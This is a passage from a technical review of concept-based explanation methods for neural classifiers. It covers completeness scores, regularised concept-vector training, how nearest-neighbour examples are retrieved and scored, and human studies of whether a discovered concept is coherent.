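where A is the best accuracy that any g can reach from the concept scores, F is the classifier's own accuracy, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. All three refer to validation data, which the training did not use. A score of 0 means that the concepts are no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means that they recover all of the classifier's accuracy. For a task with several yes-or-no labels per input, the accuracies are averages over the labels.

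Their film-review classifier has an accuracy of 0.9, and four concepts reach a completeness of 0.97. If guessing gets half the reviews right, the concept scores alone give an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.888, or about 150 fewer correct answers on the 12,500 test reviews.

Completeness depends strongly on r, the accuracy of random guessing. Suppose a classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 and the concepts recover an accuracy of 0.7. With two equally common classes, r is 0.5 and completeness is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With 50 equally common classes, r is 0.02 and completeness is 0.68/0.88 = 0.77. Completeness scores should therefore not be compared across tasks as if they were accuracies.

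Completeness also compares overall accuracy rather than individual predictions. In the film-review example, the classifier is wrong on 10% of reviews and the version that uses only concept scores is wrong on 11.2%. The two disagree on 1.2% of reviews if the concept-only version repeats all of the classifier's errors, and on 21.2% if they share no errors, but completeness is 0.97 in both cases. The score can also exceed 1, because g learns from the true labels and could correct some of the classifier's mistakes.

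The phrase "any g" is also an idealisation. In practice, researchers train one g and report its accuracy, so the measured completeness may be too low if a better g exists.

Concepts can make no sense to people even when their completeness score is very high. Yeh and colleagues point out that the network may then be basing its decisions on things that are hard to explain. They also note that the same formula can measure how well concepts explain a dataset without any classifier, if the true labels replace the classifier's predictions.

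### A case where one missing concept costs everything

Yeh and colleagues use the function XOR to show why a set of concepts needs its own score. The XOR of several yes-or-no features is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a classifier computes the XOR of three features, each of which is 1 half the time, independently of the others. If the first is 1 and the second is 0, the output is 1 when the third is 0, and 0 when it is 1. Both are equally likely, so knowing only two of the features doesn't help predict the output. Completeness is therefore 0 with any two features as concepts, and 1 with all three. For any number of features, leaving out just one lowers completeness from 1 to 0.

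Yeh and colleagues say that TCAV might fail to find such concepts, because it measures only how the class score responds to a tiny step in one direction. For example, a smooth version of XOR for two features is s = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂. Its rate of change with x₁ is 1 − 2x₂, which is 1 when x₂ is 0 and −1 when x₂ is 1. The inputs with an output of 1 are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a small increase in x₁ raises the score for the first and lowers it for the second. The TCAV score for x₁ is therefore 0.5, which Kim and colleagues treat as a sign of no effect, even though the output depends entirely on x₁ and x₂.

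A NeurIPS reviewer of Yeh and colleagues' paper called this example pathological because a subset of the concepts usually provides partial information. The reviewer also worried that training would struggle in such cases. If two of three vectors are right and the third is wrong, accuracy is still at chance, so the gradient provides little information about how to adjust the vectors.

The method found the right concepts in Yeh and colleagues' test on synthetic pictures of shapes, where five of the 15 labels involved XOR. This only partly answers the worry, because some of the other labels are simpler, such as whether one particular shape is present, and each of the five relevant shapes appears in at least one of these simpler labels. Each shape could therefore be learned separately during training. A classifier with only XOR labels would be a harder test.

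### The training objective

Accuracy is awkward to optimise directly, because it stays constant while a probability shifts from 0.6 to 0.9 and then jumps when a prediction flips. Yeh and colleagues instead maximise the logarithm of the probability that h gives to the true label y. The full objective, maximised over the concept vectors c₁, …, cₘ and the network g, is

log h_y(g(v(x))) + R(c),

where v(x) is the list of concept scores for the input x. The first term is highest when the concept scores lead h to the right label with full confidence. The second term is a regulariser, an addition meant to make the concepts easier for people to interpret:

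R(c) = λ₁ × (average closeness) − λ₂ × (average similarity).

The average closeness is the mean dot product between each of the m concept vectors and the K parts in the training data whose dot products with it are highest. The average similarity is the mean dot product over all pairs of different concept vectors. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight these two terms. The closeness term should give each concept a tight group of neighbours, such as patches that all show grass, and the similarity term should keep two vectors from representing the same thing.

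The best g depends on the concept vectors, so a second NeurIPS reviewer asked whether g had to be refitted after every change to them. Yeh and colleagues instead update the vectors and g together. When training settles, g is at least locally optimal for the final vectors, meaning small changes to g would not improve it.

Yeh and colleagues also compare the method to topic modelling, a technique for finding recurring themes in documents. In this analogy, each part of an input has a hidden topic, and the topics together determine the label. The correct calculation would average the label's probability over the topics each part might have, but they calculate it from the average topic instead. The reviewer who asked about refitting g thought this was a very poor approximation unless there is little uncertainty about the topics. The objection weakens the analogy more than the method, since one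 can train on the objective without believing that the data arose this way.

### The regulariser on four patches

Suppose there are two concept vectors and four patches whose activations are scaled to length 1. Two patches of grass have the activations (1, 0) and (0.96, 0.28), and two patches of faces have (0, 1) and (0.28, 0.96). Let K be 2.

If the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two patches nearest to the first are the grass patches, with dot products of 1 and 0.96. The two nearest to the second are the face patches, with the same dot products. The average closeness is (1 + 0.96 + 1 + 0.96)/4 = 0.98, and the similarity between the two vectors is 0. With λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.1, R is 0.098. The table compares this pair with three others.

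| Concept vectors | Closeness | Similarity | R | R without the similarity term | R without the closeness term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.14) and (0.14, 0.99) | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.071 | 0.099 | −0.028 |
| (0.99, 0.14) twice | 0.99 | 1 | −0.001 | 0.099 | −0.1 |
| (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.48 | −0.96 | 0.144 | 0.048 | 0.096 |

The second pair points at the centres of the two groups, and the third consists of two copies of the grass vector. Without the similarity term, both pairs score 0.099, so the regulariser doesn't prevent duplicates. The prediction term might prevent them if the classifier's predictions depend on faces, but it doesn't penalise a spare vector that repeats another.

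Without the closeness term, the fourth pair scores best by a wide margin. Its vectors point in almost opposite directions, and neither is near any patch. The best match for (0.6, −0.8) is a grass patch with a dot product of only 0.6. Its nearest neighbours are still grass in this tiny example, but with thousands of patches, a vector so far from all of them could have quite mixed neighbours.

The fourth pair also has the highest R when both terms are present. The similarity term penalises vectors for pointing the same way, but it also keeps rewarding them for moving apart beyond a right angle. The prediction term doesn't prevent this, because with β = 0.2 the grass patches still score only on the first vector and the faces only on the second. In this example, λ₁ would have to be about twice λ₂ for the first pair to have a higher R than the fourth.

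This problem shrinks as the number of concepts grows, because many vectors can't all point away from each other. The average pairwise similarity of m unit vectors is at least −1/(m − 1). This minimum is −1 for two vectors, −1/3 for the four in the film-review classifier, and about −0.014 for 70.

With many vectors, however, a single duplicate barely changes the average. Among 70 vectors there are 70 × 69 = 4,830 ordered pairs, so making two perpendicular vectors identical raises the average similarity by 2/4,830, or 0.0004. Even with λ₂ = 10, this lowers the objective by only 0.004, about as much as a drop in the true label's probability from 0.904 to 0.900. That may be why Yeh and colleagues had to remove duplicates by hand from the 70 concepts they trained for a classifier of animal photographs. They dropped one of any two vectors with a dot product above 0.95, which left 53.

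### Choosing the settings

Yeh and colleagues set K to half the average number of training examples per class. The animal photographs include 26,905 training images in 50 classes, an average of 538 per class, so K is 269. Training usually handles a small batch of images at a time, and the rule then applies to the batch. A batch of 500 images from 50 classes would have about ten per class, so K would be 5. Yeh and colleagues say K should normally reflect how often one expects a concept to occur. A concept much rarer than K would be at a disadvantage, because some of its K nearest parts would have to show something else.

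The other settings differed between the three classifiers they studied.

| | Synthetic shapes | Film reviews | Animal photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the classifier | 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Number of concepts | 5 | 4 | 70, later 53 |
| λ₁ and λ₂ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| β | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Running time on one graphics card | Under 20 minutes | Under 20 minutes | About 3 hours |

(The running times include calculating how important each concept is with ConceptSHAP, a method that divides the completeness score among the concepts.)

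Yeh and colleagues used much larger values of λ₁ and λ₂ for the animals because the network was deeper and harder to optimise, and they wanted the concepts to stay interpretable. In general, they suggest raising both constants as far as possible while keeping completeness high, usually above 0.95.

For the synthetic shapes, Yeh and colleagues varied each setting in turn while holding the others fixed. Completeness and an automatic score for how well the concept vectors matched the true shapes both stayed above 0.93 for λ₁ and λ₂ between 0.05 and 0.3 and for β between 0 and 0.3. For the animals, completeness stayed above 0.9 for λ₁ and λ₂ between 2 and 20. They conclude that the method is not too sensitive to these choices.

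That seems fair within each task, but the two tasks' ranges for λ₁ and λ₂ don't overlap, so anyone applying the method to a new classifier has to search for suitable values again. The result for the animals also measures only completeness. Two runs could both score above 0.9 and still return different concepts, and only the synthetic test, where the correct concepts were known, included a check for that.

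The user also has to choose the number of concepts, the layer, and the structure of g. The NeurIPS reviewer who complained about the number of settings objected in particular to the advice to move back through the layers until the user is "happy", which is hard to turn into a procedure. The user can't choose the layer by completeness alone, because completeness doesn't measure whether the parts at that layer are a useful size to look at.

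### Training without the prediction term

Yeh and colleagues also trained the vectors on R(c) alone, without the prediction term. R(c) contains neither the labels nor h, so this training only moves the vectors towards dense groups of activations and away from each other. Completeness was much lower than with the full objective on both the synthetic shapes and the animals, which shows that tight, well-separated groups of neighbours are not enough to preserve a classifier's predictions.

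The full method also had higher completeness than PCA, k-means and ACE on both datasets. This result is less impressive because only the full method trains on something very close to completeness. Using validation data rules out simple memorisation, but a fairer comparison would also need a measure that none of the methods had trained on.

### When PCA would be just as good

PCA and completeness both concern how much is lost when a few numbers replace many. An early abstract by Yeh and colleagues reports that two definitions of completeness, one based on performance and one on variability, lead to PCA under certain assumptions. The later paper by Yeh and colleagues proves that the first m principal components maximise a version of completeness that uses squared error instead of accuracy, if all of the following conditions hold:

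- h preserves distances, so that two activations are exactly as far apart as the outputs they lead to.
- The classifier gives a probability of 1 to the true class of every validation example.
- Each input has only one part.
- The concept scores are plain dot products, without a threshold or scaling.
- The map from the scores back to activations is linear.

The proof starts with PCA, which finds the m directions from which the activations can be rebuilt with the smallest total squared error. Since h preserves distances, the same directions give the smallest squared error in the outputs. The outputs equal the true labels, so this is also the smallest squared error in predicting the labels. The best linear way to rebuild an activation from its dot products with these directions is to project it onto them, which is what PCA does.

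Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions extremely stringent, and the first two together are even stricter than they look. If every photograph of a rabbit leads to the same output and h preserves distances, then all rabbit photographs must have the same activation. Each class would be a single point, with no variation inside it for a concept to describe. If the classes were equally common, the points would also be equally far apart, and PCA would give no basis for choosing one direction among them over another.

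Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, need much less. They require only that h never magnifies a distance by more than some factor L. They then compare three errors, each a root mean square over the inputs:

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The reconstruction error is the distance between the original and rebuilt activations, and the fidelity error is the distance between the outputs that h gives for them. The completeness error is the smallest distance from the classifier's outputs that any function of the concept scores could achieve. It can't exceed the fidelity error, because rebuilding the activations and running h is one such function. (This differs from Yeh and colleagues' measure, which uses accuracy and always passes through h.)

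In the example that opened this section, let the output be ten times the second number, so L is 10. PCA loses only the second number, which gives a reconstruction error of 1. The rebuilt activations all give an output of 0, but the true outputs are 10 and −10, so the fidelity error is 10. No function of the first number does better, so the completeness error is also 10.

If we keep only the second number, the reconstruction error rises to 20, but the outputs are exactly right and the other two errors fall to 0. A small reconstruction error limits how much the predictions can change, but a large one may not change them at all. Concept vectors trained to preserve the predictions therefore don't have to reconstruct whatever h ignores.

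### Keeping both the activations and the predictions

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that a low reconstruction error offers no control over the predictions. This conclusion is too strong for any one classifier with a finite L, given the bound that Kůr and colleagues prove, but the bound may be too loose to be useful when L is large.

Their own method, FACE, keeps NMF and adds a penalty for changing the predictions. It minimises

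½‖A − UVᵀ‖² + λ × KL(h(A) ‖ h(UVᵀ)).

The first term is the usual reconstruction error. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the class probabilities for the original activations and those for the rebuilt ones. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Keeping it small directly limits how much the predictions change. If it is 0.02 for an image, for example, the absolute differences in the class probabilities add up to at most √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. In the test where CRAFT kept the right label for 40% of the train images, FACE kept it for every image in every class.

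FACE needs no network g, because UVᵀ is already a table of activations that h can process. It also trains on the classifier's own predictions, while Yeh and colleagues train on the true labels. If the classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, FACE looks for concepts that reproduce the mistake, but Yeh and colleagues' objective improves when g corrects it.

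## Retrieving and scoring a concept's nearest neighbours

Concept vectors are lists of numbers that a person can't interpret directly, whether a method trains them on activations or on predictions. To find out what a vector might represent, an analyst retrieves its nearest neighbours as follows.

1. Choose a pool of samples, such as the training photographs.
2. Run every sample through Φ and record the activation of every part.
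3. Measure how close each activation is to the concept vector, and rank the parts.
4. Keep the K closest parts.
5. If several of these come from the same photograph or text, keep only the closest one.
6. Find the pixels or words that each remaining part covers.
7. Display them side by side and look for what they have in common.

Yeh and colleagues include step 5 for photographs to make the examples more diverse, because adjacent parts overlap so much that parts of a single lawn could otherwise fill the display. The step can also make a rare concept look common, because 50 parts from six photographs appear as six different pictures.

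Some researchers rank whole pictures instead of parts. Chiaburu and colleagues take the ten pictures with the highest average score over all patches. Suppose one picture has one patch that scores 0.95 and 48 that score 0.1, and another has 49 patches that all score 0.5. The first ranks higher by best patch, but the second ranks higher by average, 0.5 to 0.12. Averaging therefore favours concepts that fill a picture, such as grass, over small ones, such as eyes.

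### Three measures of closeness

The measure of closeness used in step 3 can change which patch comes first. Suppose the concept vector is (1, 0) and there are three patches.

| Patch | Euclidean distance | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.14 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| (3, 3) | 3.61 | 3 | 0.71 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, so the nearest neighbour is the point with the smallest value, (0.9, 0.1). The dot product is largest for (3, 3) because that point's coordinates are large, even though it extends as far along the second axis as along the first. The cosine is largest for (0.5, 0), which points in exactly the same direction as the concept vector. It would be equally large for (0.005, 0), although a patch that barely activates the layer may not show much of anything.

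The three rankings coincide once every vector has length 1. For any activation a and concept vector c,

‖a − c‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖c‖² − 2a · c.

If both lengths are 1, the right-hand side is 2 − 2a · c, and the dot product equals the cosine. The patch with the largest dot product then also has the largest cosine and the smallest distance. Scaling the three patches to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.11), (0.71, 0.71) and (1, 0), and all three measures rank the third patch first, the first patch second and the second patch last.

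Scaling only the concept vector is not enough. Its length affects the ranking by Euclidean distance, but not by dot product or cosine. If we replace (1, 0) with (10, 0), the distances become 9.1, 7.6 and 9.5, and (3, 3) comes first. Euclidean distance is therefore better suited to a cluster centre, which is an average activation with a meaningful length, than to a pure direction.

Different families of methods use different measures.

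| Method | What it ranks by | Do larger activations rank higher? |
|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Cosine | No |
| Yeh and colleagues | Dot product of vectors with length 1 | No |
| ACE | Euclidean distance to the cluster's centre | Only up to a point near the centre |
| ICE and CRAFT | Score from NMF | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Score from the encoder | Usually |

Ghorbani and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for ACE because earlier work had found that, in the final layers of image classifiers, it matches people's sense of which pictures look alike.

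NMF scores differ from dot products because NMF fits all the concepts to each activation together. Suppose the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) has a dot product of 3 with the first vector, but its NMF score on the first concept is 0 because it is exactly five times the second vector. The activation (2, 0) has a dot product of 2 with the first vector and an NMF score of 2 on the first concept. ICE and CRAFT would therefore rank (2, 0) above (3, 4) as an example of the first concept.

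In a sparse autoencoder, the encoder computes a concept's scores and the decoder contains its vector. The encoder's row for the concept may point in a different direction from that vector, so the highest-scoring examples may not be the activations closest to the vector.

A method can also use one measure to find a concept and another to retrieve its neighbours. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (O'Mahony et al., 2023) starts with the 100 images that most activate a neuron, clusters them by Euclidean distance, and averages each cluster to get a concept vector. For one neuron in Inception-V3, this produced a vector for apples and another for sports scenes. The method then retrieves the images with the largest projections onto each vector. These images can lie well beyond the cluster's centre, so they may be more extreme than the ones that defined the concept.

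### What Yeh and colleagues retrieved

Yeh and colleagues kept 53 concepts for Animals with Attributes, a dataset of animal photographs, and several of these concepts are backgrounds. They describe the neighbours of one vector as grass, and those of others as sky or ocean, sandy wilderness, and a grey surface like an asphalt road. The neighbours of other vectors show ears, faces seen from the side, or wolf-like faces in two colours.

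Many of these concepts matter to more than one class. Grass is important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, which Yeh and colleagues attribute to their shared prairie habitat. Rabbits, squirrels and weasels share the oval head with black eyes, while bobcats, lions, leopards, tigers, antelopes and gorillas share another head shape. A method that learns separate concepts for each class would not show this sharing directly.

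The labels are less certain than the vectors. Yeh and colleagues describe the last head shape as "more rectangular" in one place and as the face of a cat-like animal in another, but only the first description fits antelopes and gorillas. They describe another concept as furry or rough texture with a plain background, so the vector could represent the fur, the background or the combination.

Each of the four film-review concepts appears both as fragments of up to ten words and as a count of how often each word occurs in the concept's 500 nearest neighbours, leaving out very common words such as "the".

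| Concept | Part of a close fragment | Most frequent words | How Yeh and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "poorly constructed what comes across as interesting" | worst (168), ever (69), movie (61), seen (55) | Direct criticism |
| 2 | "i feel like i was ripped off" | not (58), movie (39), make (25), too (23) | Negative comments |
| 3 | "marie has a crush on her attractive" | movies (19), like (18), see (16), movie (15) | Plot, without direct praise or criticism |
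| 4 | "my adult son peter falk is excellent" | excellent (50), film (25), perfectly (19), wonderful (19) | Strong praise |

The word counts support the first and fourth interpretations well. They give the third little support because its most frequent word appears only 19 times in 500 fragments and would be common in any film review. Comparing the counts with those for 500 random fragments would show which words are unusually frequent.

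The counts may also overstate the evidence. If the fragments overlap, a single "worst" can appear in up to ten of them, so 168 appearances could come from as few as 17 occurrences in the reviews. In a longer list of neighbours for the first concept, the fragment about "wasting my time" appears twice.

### The neighbour-quality score

To measure how good a concept's neighbours are as examples, Yeh and colleagues average their dot products with the concept vector:

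R₁(c) = (1/K) × Σ c · φ(x),

where the sum covers the K closest parts from images of the class on display. (Their printed formula adds up all the concepts and leaves out the division, but they describe the score as an average.) If a vector's four nearest patches have dot products of 0.95, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.6, the score is 0.825.

For each animal class, they display the three concepts with the highest ConceptSHAP scores for that class among those with R₁ above 0.8. A dot product of 0.8 between vectors of length 1 corresponds to an angle of 37 degrees. Two patches can be this close to the concept and still be quite far from each other. For the concept (1, 0), the patches (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both score 0.8, but their dot product with each other is only 0.28. In a large set of neighbours, however, an average dot product of 0.8 with the concept vector guarantees an average of at least about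 0.64 between pairs of neighbours.

Whether a score of 0.8 is high depends on how similar the layer's activations are in general. For example, (0.71, 0.71) is a concept vector halfway between the grass patches (4, 1) and (5, 1) and the faces (1, 4) and (1, 5), all scaled to length 1. Its two nearest neighbours are one grass patch and one face. Both have a dot product of 0.86 with it, so this mixture passes the cut-off. When activation values cannot be negative, all the activations point towards the same corner of the space, which raises the score of any vector pointing there. The score therefore needs a baseline, such as the values that random directions reach in the same layer.

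A high R₁ is also weak evidence that the method has found good concepts, because the closeness term in the training objective already rewards almost the same quantity. R₁ differs mainly in using one concept and one class at a time. The displayed neighbours are also training patches, so training had already pulled the vectors towards patches like these.

The cut-off then removes any concept with scattered neighbours from the display, even one that matters a great deal to a class. The remaining examples can therefore illustrate the method's best results, but they can't show how often it succeeds. A fairer test would calculate R₁ for all 53 concepts on the 2,965 photographs that Yeh and colleagues set aside for evaluation.

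*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly ranks the autoencoder's concepts, using each concept's mean score over its 50 highest-scoring patches, and keeps the top 100 for inspection. The patches come from the test set, which avoids one of the problems above. But the scores are not scaled to a common length, so a concept can rank high because its scores are large, even if its patches have little in common.

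### How many neighbours to examine

Ten neighbours are quick to look at but cover only the top of the ranking. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much this leaves out for single neurons, which correspond to the axes of activation space. They set the neurons in the classifier ResNet-50 to zero one at a time and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images.

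| Images that activate the neuron most | Average share of the neuron's total effect |
|---|---|
| Top 15 | 0.26% |
| Top 100 | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 77% |

The top 15 images each have more than eight times the average effect, but there are too few of them to account for much of the total. Lower-ranked images may also show something different. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing but also responded, less strongly, to dog-like animals, which someone looking only at the top images would miss.

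*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which presents a method for naming neurons automatically, reports a similar drift. Its descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% often showed different things. This may be partly because the pool runs out of examples. If only 50 of 50,000 images show an object, they make up 0.1% of the pool, and every image ranked below them must show something else. Colours, which are much more common, stayed consistent further down the ranking.

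The middle of the ranking can also expose a classifier's mistakes. *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) shows a case where mid-range examples reveal a bias the model has learned that the top examples do not.

Yeh and colleagues think differences among low dot products are meaningless, which would justify looking only at the nearest neighbours. But β is 0 for the animals, so every positive dot product contributes to the concept scores. The completeness of the 53 concepts may therefore depend partly on moderately close patches that don't appear among the nearest neighbours.

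An analyst can address this by also showing random samples from lower in the ranking. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ask people to judge whether a description fits a neuron's activations across all inputs. The researchers select the most informative inputs to show them, which makes the evaluation about 30 times cheaper than sampling evenly.

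### What the pool leaves out

Unlabelled neighbours can only come from the pool, so the choice of pool limits what we can learn from them. For example, the "sky or ocean" vector might respond to any smooth blue area, and if the animal photographs contain no blue walls, we can't rule this out by looking at its neighbours. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found a similar weakness in methods that explain a model using a separate dataset with labelled concepts, where changing the dataset led to very different explanations of the same model.

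Yeh and colleagues narrow the pool further by taking a class's examples only from images of that class. If all the heads shown come from rabbit photographs, they will look alike partly because they are all rabbits. Comparing examples from several classes shows what the vector picks out more generally.

Retrieving images from a dataset other than the training data is a stronger check. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on one image collection and retrieved the top images from four others. For a concept they named "asleep", these images showed sleeping animals of different species. But they chose their examples from concepts whose vectors closely matched their names, so these are probably among the better ones. Kim and colleagues took a simpler precaution: when they sorted pictures by concept, they used only pictures that had not been used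 to fit the vector.

### Highlighting the pixels and words that matter

Even a good set of neighbours can leave the viewer unsure which part of each image to look at. Receptive fields in the last layers are so wide that a crop is only a guess at which pixels mattered. Ghorbani and colleagues show each segment above the picture it came from, so the viewer can at least see its surroundings.

Zhang and colleagues turn a concept's scores at all grid positions into a heatmap. They rescale it so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and highlight everything above 0.5. If each picture's heatmap is rescaled separately, scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become 0, 0.5 and 1. The third position is then highlighted as clearly as if its score had been 30, although the concept is barely present.

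Fel and colleagues instead trace a concept's score back through the network to map the pixels that influenced it. They tested whether these maps help people learn to predict a classifier's decisions on new pictures. Averaged over three sessions, people who saw only CRAFT's concepts were right 85% of the time on huskies and wolves, and those who also saw the maps were right 94%. The maps made little difference in the other two tasks, which involved leaves and two kinds of fox.

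Fragments of text raise the same problem. One neighbour of the third film-review concept, which Yeh and colleagues consider mostly positive, is "better than most sequels for tv movies i hate". An analyst can't tell from the fragment alone whether "better", "sequels" or the whole phrase brought it close to the vector, but could find out by removing one word at a time and recalculating the dot product. If removing "better" lowered it from 0.9 to 0.4 but removing "hate" barely changed it, "better" would matter much more than "hate".

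Tools for language models can show a separate score for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool that underlines each token in a colour representing its score. Five PhD students tried it on a news article classifier, and a common request was to see the whole article instead of a few words around the highest-scoring token. Some students found concepts linked to many errors, but couldn't tell from the snippets whether the classifier or the article's label was wrong.

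In such a model, words outside the snippet can also influence the scores inside it. Kerrigan and colleagues note that if a user copies a snippet into the tool's test box, its scores may differ from those in the original article.

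## Measuring whether people agree on a discovered concept

An analyst who looks at ten neighbours will usually find something they have in common, so researchers show the same neighbours to several people and compare their answers. Yeh and colleagues did this with artificial pictures of shapes, for which they also knew the concepts a good method should find.

### The synthetic-shapes study

Each picture contains up to 15 different shapes, such as a cross. Each shape has a 50% chance of appearing, independently of the others, and has a random position and one of seven colours, chosen at random. The classifier predicts 15 yes-or-no labels for each picture, but these depend only on the first five shapes. For example, one label is whether shape 3 is present, and another is whether exactly one of shapes 2 and 3 is present. The five vectors that best explain the classifier should therefore represent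 the first five shapes.

Yeh and colleagues compared their method, which trains the vectors on predictions, with PCA, k-means and two versions of ACE. One version used square patches, and the other used ACE's usual superpixel segments. Each method returned five vectors.

The judges were 20 graduate students who knew some machine learning and did not report being colour-blind. Each student judged two randomly chosen methods, so every method had eight judges. For each vector, the student looked at its ten nearest neighbours and chose the most common and coherent shape from a list of all 15.

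Yeh and colleagues then scored the answers in two ways. The number of correct answers is the number of different relevant shapes a student chose. A student who answers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5 scores 3, because shape 7 is irrelevant and the second 5 is a repeat. The number of agreed answers is the number of times a student gave the most common answer among the eight judges. If the most common answers are 1, 2, 5, 7 and 5, a student who answers 1, 2, 5, 7 and 10 scores 4.

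| Method | Correct answers out of 5 | Agreed answers out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors trained on predictions | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| PCA | 3.875 | 4.375 |
| K-means | 3.75 | 4.75 |
| ACE on patches | 3.0 | 4.625 |
| ACE on superpixels | 2.75 | 4.75 |
| Uniform random guessing | about 1.5 | about 1.3 |

The last row is a calculation rather than a result. It assumes that every answer is equally likely to be any of the 15 shapes. A particular relevant shape is then missing from all five of a student's answers with probability (14/15)⁵ = 0.708, so it appears with probability 0.292. With five relevant shapes, the expected number of correct answers is 5 × 0.292 = 1.46.

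To calculate the number of agreed answers, we need to know how many votes the most common answer gets when eight students guess. It gets one vote 10% of the time, two votes 71%, three votes 17%, and more than three about 2%. The average is 2.1 votes out of eight, or 26.3%, so five questions give an average of 5 × 0.263 = 1.32 agreed answers.

Real students can see which shapes occur in the neighbours, so even a careless one would probably agree with the others more often than the guessing level. Still, agreement is far above that level for every method. It differs only slightly between methods, while the differences in correct answers are much larger. With ACE on superpixels, 38 of the 40 answers matched the most common one, but the students found fewer than three of the five relevant shapes on average.

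People can therefore agree on the wrong concept. The students may have read the pictures correctly, since a vector's neighbours may really all show shape 7, but they had no way of knowing that shape 7 has nothing to do with the labels.

Yeh and colleagues give three reasons why the other methods did worse. Some returned the same shape more than once, as ACE did with two of its five vectors. Some returned an irrelevant shape. Some mixed shapes, as with one PCA vector whose ten neighbours all contained the same two shapes. Only mixing should reduce agreement, because the students then have to pick one of two equally good answers, and PCA did have the lowest agreement. An even split on that one question would reduce the score from 5 to 4.5, which accounts for most of the shortfall.

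Each method had only eight judges, but their judgments hardly differed. All eight who judged ACE on patches found exactly three relevant shapes. A bigger uncertainty is that all eight judged the same five vectors. K-means, for instance, can return different clusters from a different starting point, and adding judges would not reveal this variation.

### Finding the intruder

Researchers can use an intruder test to check whether a concept is coherent. A judge sees several examples of the concept and one example of something else, and picks the one that doesn't belong. The test is useful because photographs don't come with a list of the concepts a classifier should use. Earlier research on topic models used the same idea.

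Ghorbani and colleagues asked 30 people to find the intruder among six images in each question. After four practice questions, participants answered 15 questions using concepts from ACE and 15 using concepts that people had labelled by hand in an existing dataset. On average, they found 14.9 of the 15 intruders among ACE's concepts (99%) and 14.6 among the hand-labelled ones (97%), while guessing would find 2.5 in each set on average.

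ACE's concepts scored a third of a question higher than human ones, but this doesn't show that they are more coherent. Both scores are so close to the maximum that the test can hardly separate them. ACE also keeps only the segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, whereas a hand-labelled category has to include unusual examples.

Graziani and colleagues also tested 30 people, using the vectors they found with singular value decomposition. Each of the ten questions showed four examples of one concept and one of another, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Participants found the odd one out 88% of the time. The images may have been harder to interpret than ACE's, because they showed only the 20% of pixels where the concept was most active.

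In a study by O'Mahony and colleagues, eight participants, three of them experts, each answered four intruder questions about vectors derived from single neurons. All 32 answers were right, but with so few answers, the true error rate could be considerably higher than zero. If people made mistakes 9% of the time, they would still get 32 in a row right about once in 20 attempts. To avoid favouring good examples, the researchers used the first eight neurons in the layer and picked the images with a random number generator, a safeguard that many other studies lack.

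The choice of intruder strongly affects these scores. O'Mahony and colleagues' method separated one neuron's images into apples and sports scenes because their activations were far apart. People can spot a football pitch among four apples without having a precise idea of the apple concept.

### Why ACE does well on one test and badly on the other

ACE scored 99% on the intruder test but found only about three of the five relevant shapes. These results are compatible because the intruder test measures whether people see a coherent concept in a vector's neighbours, while the shape count measures how many of the relevant concepts ACE found. People also agreed about ACE's vectors in the shapes experiment, where between 92% and 95% of the students' answers matched the most common one, so most of the vectors had coherent neighbours there too.

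The number of correct answers also depends on whether the five vectors are distinct and relevant to the labels. An intruder test measures neither, because it tests one concept at a time and doesn't use the classifier's output. ACE's wavy, calm and shiny sea concepts would each pass easily if the intruder were a tree. On the shapes, returning the same concept three times would reduce the number of correct answers by two.

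Yeh and colleagues' setup of ACE may also have contributed. They formed 15 clusters and kept the five with the best TCAV scores, which can miss a shape that matters only in combination with another. Superpixels also follow colour, and the shapes' colours were random. In photographs of police vans or lionfish, colour and texture are much better guides to what belongs together.

### Choosing between similar concepts

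*Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning* (Laina, Fong and Vedaldi, 2020) measured how much harder a test becomes when the wrong answers resemble the right one. Participants saw ten pictures from a cluster and chose which of two new pictures fitted it better, so guessing would be right half the time. The clusters came from SeLa and MoCo, two networks that learn from pictures without labels, but the test works for any group of pictures, including the neighbours of a concept vector.

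In the easy version, the wrong picture came from anywhere outside the cluster. In the hard version, the wrong picture, called a hard negative, came from the cluster with the most similar average activation. Laina and colleagues sorted the clusters by purity, which is 1 when all of a cluster's pictures have the same label in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

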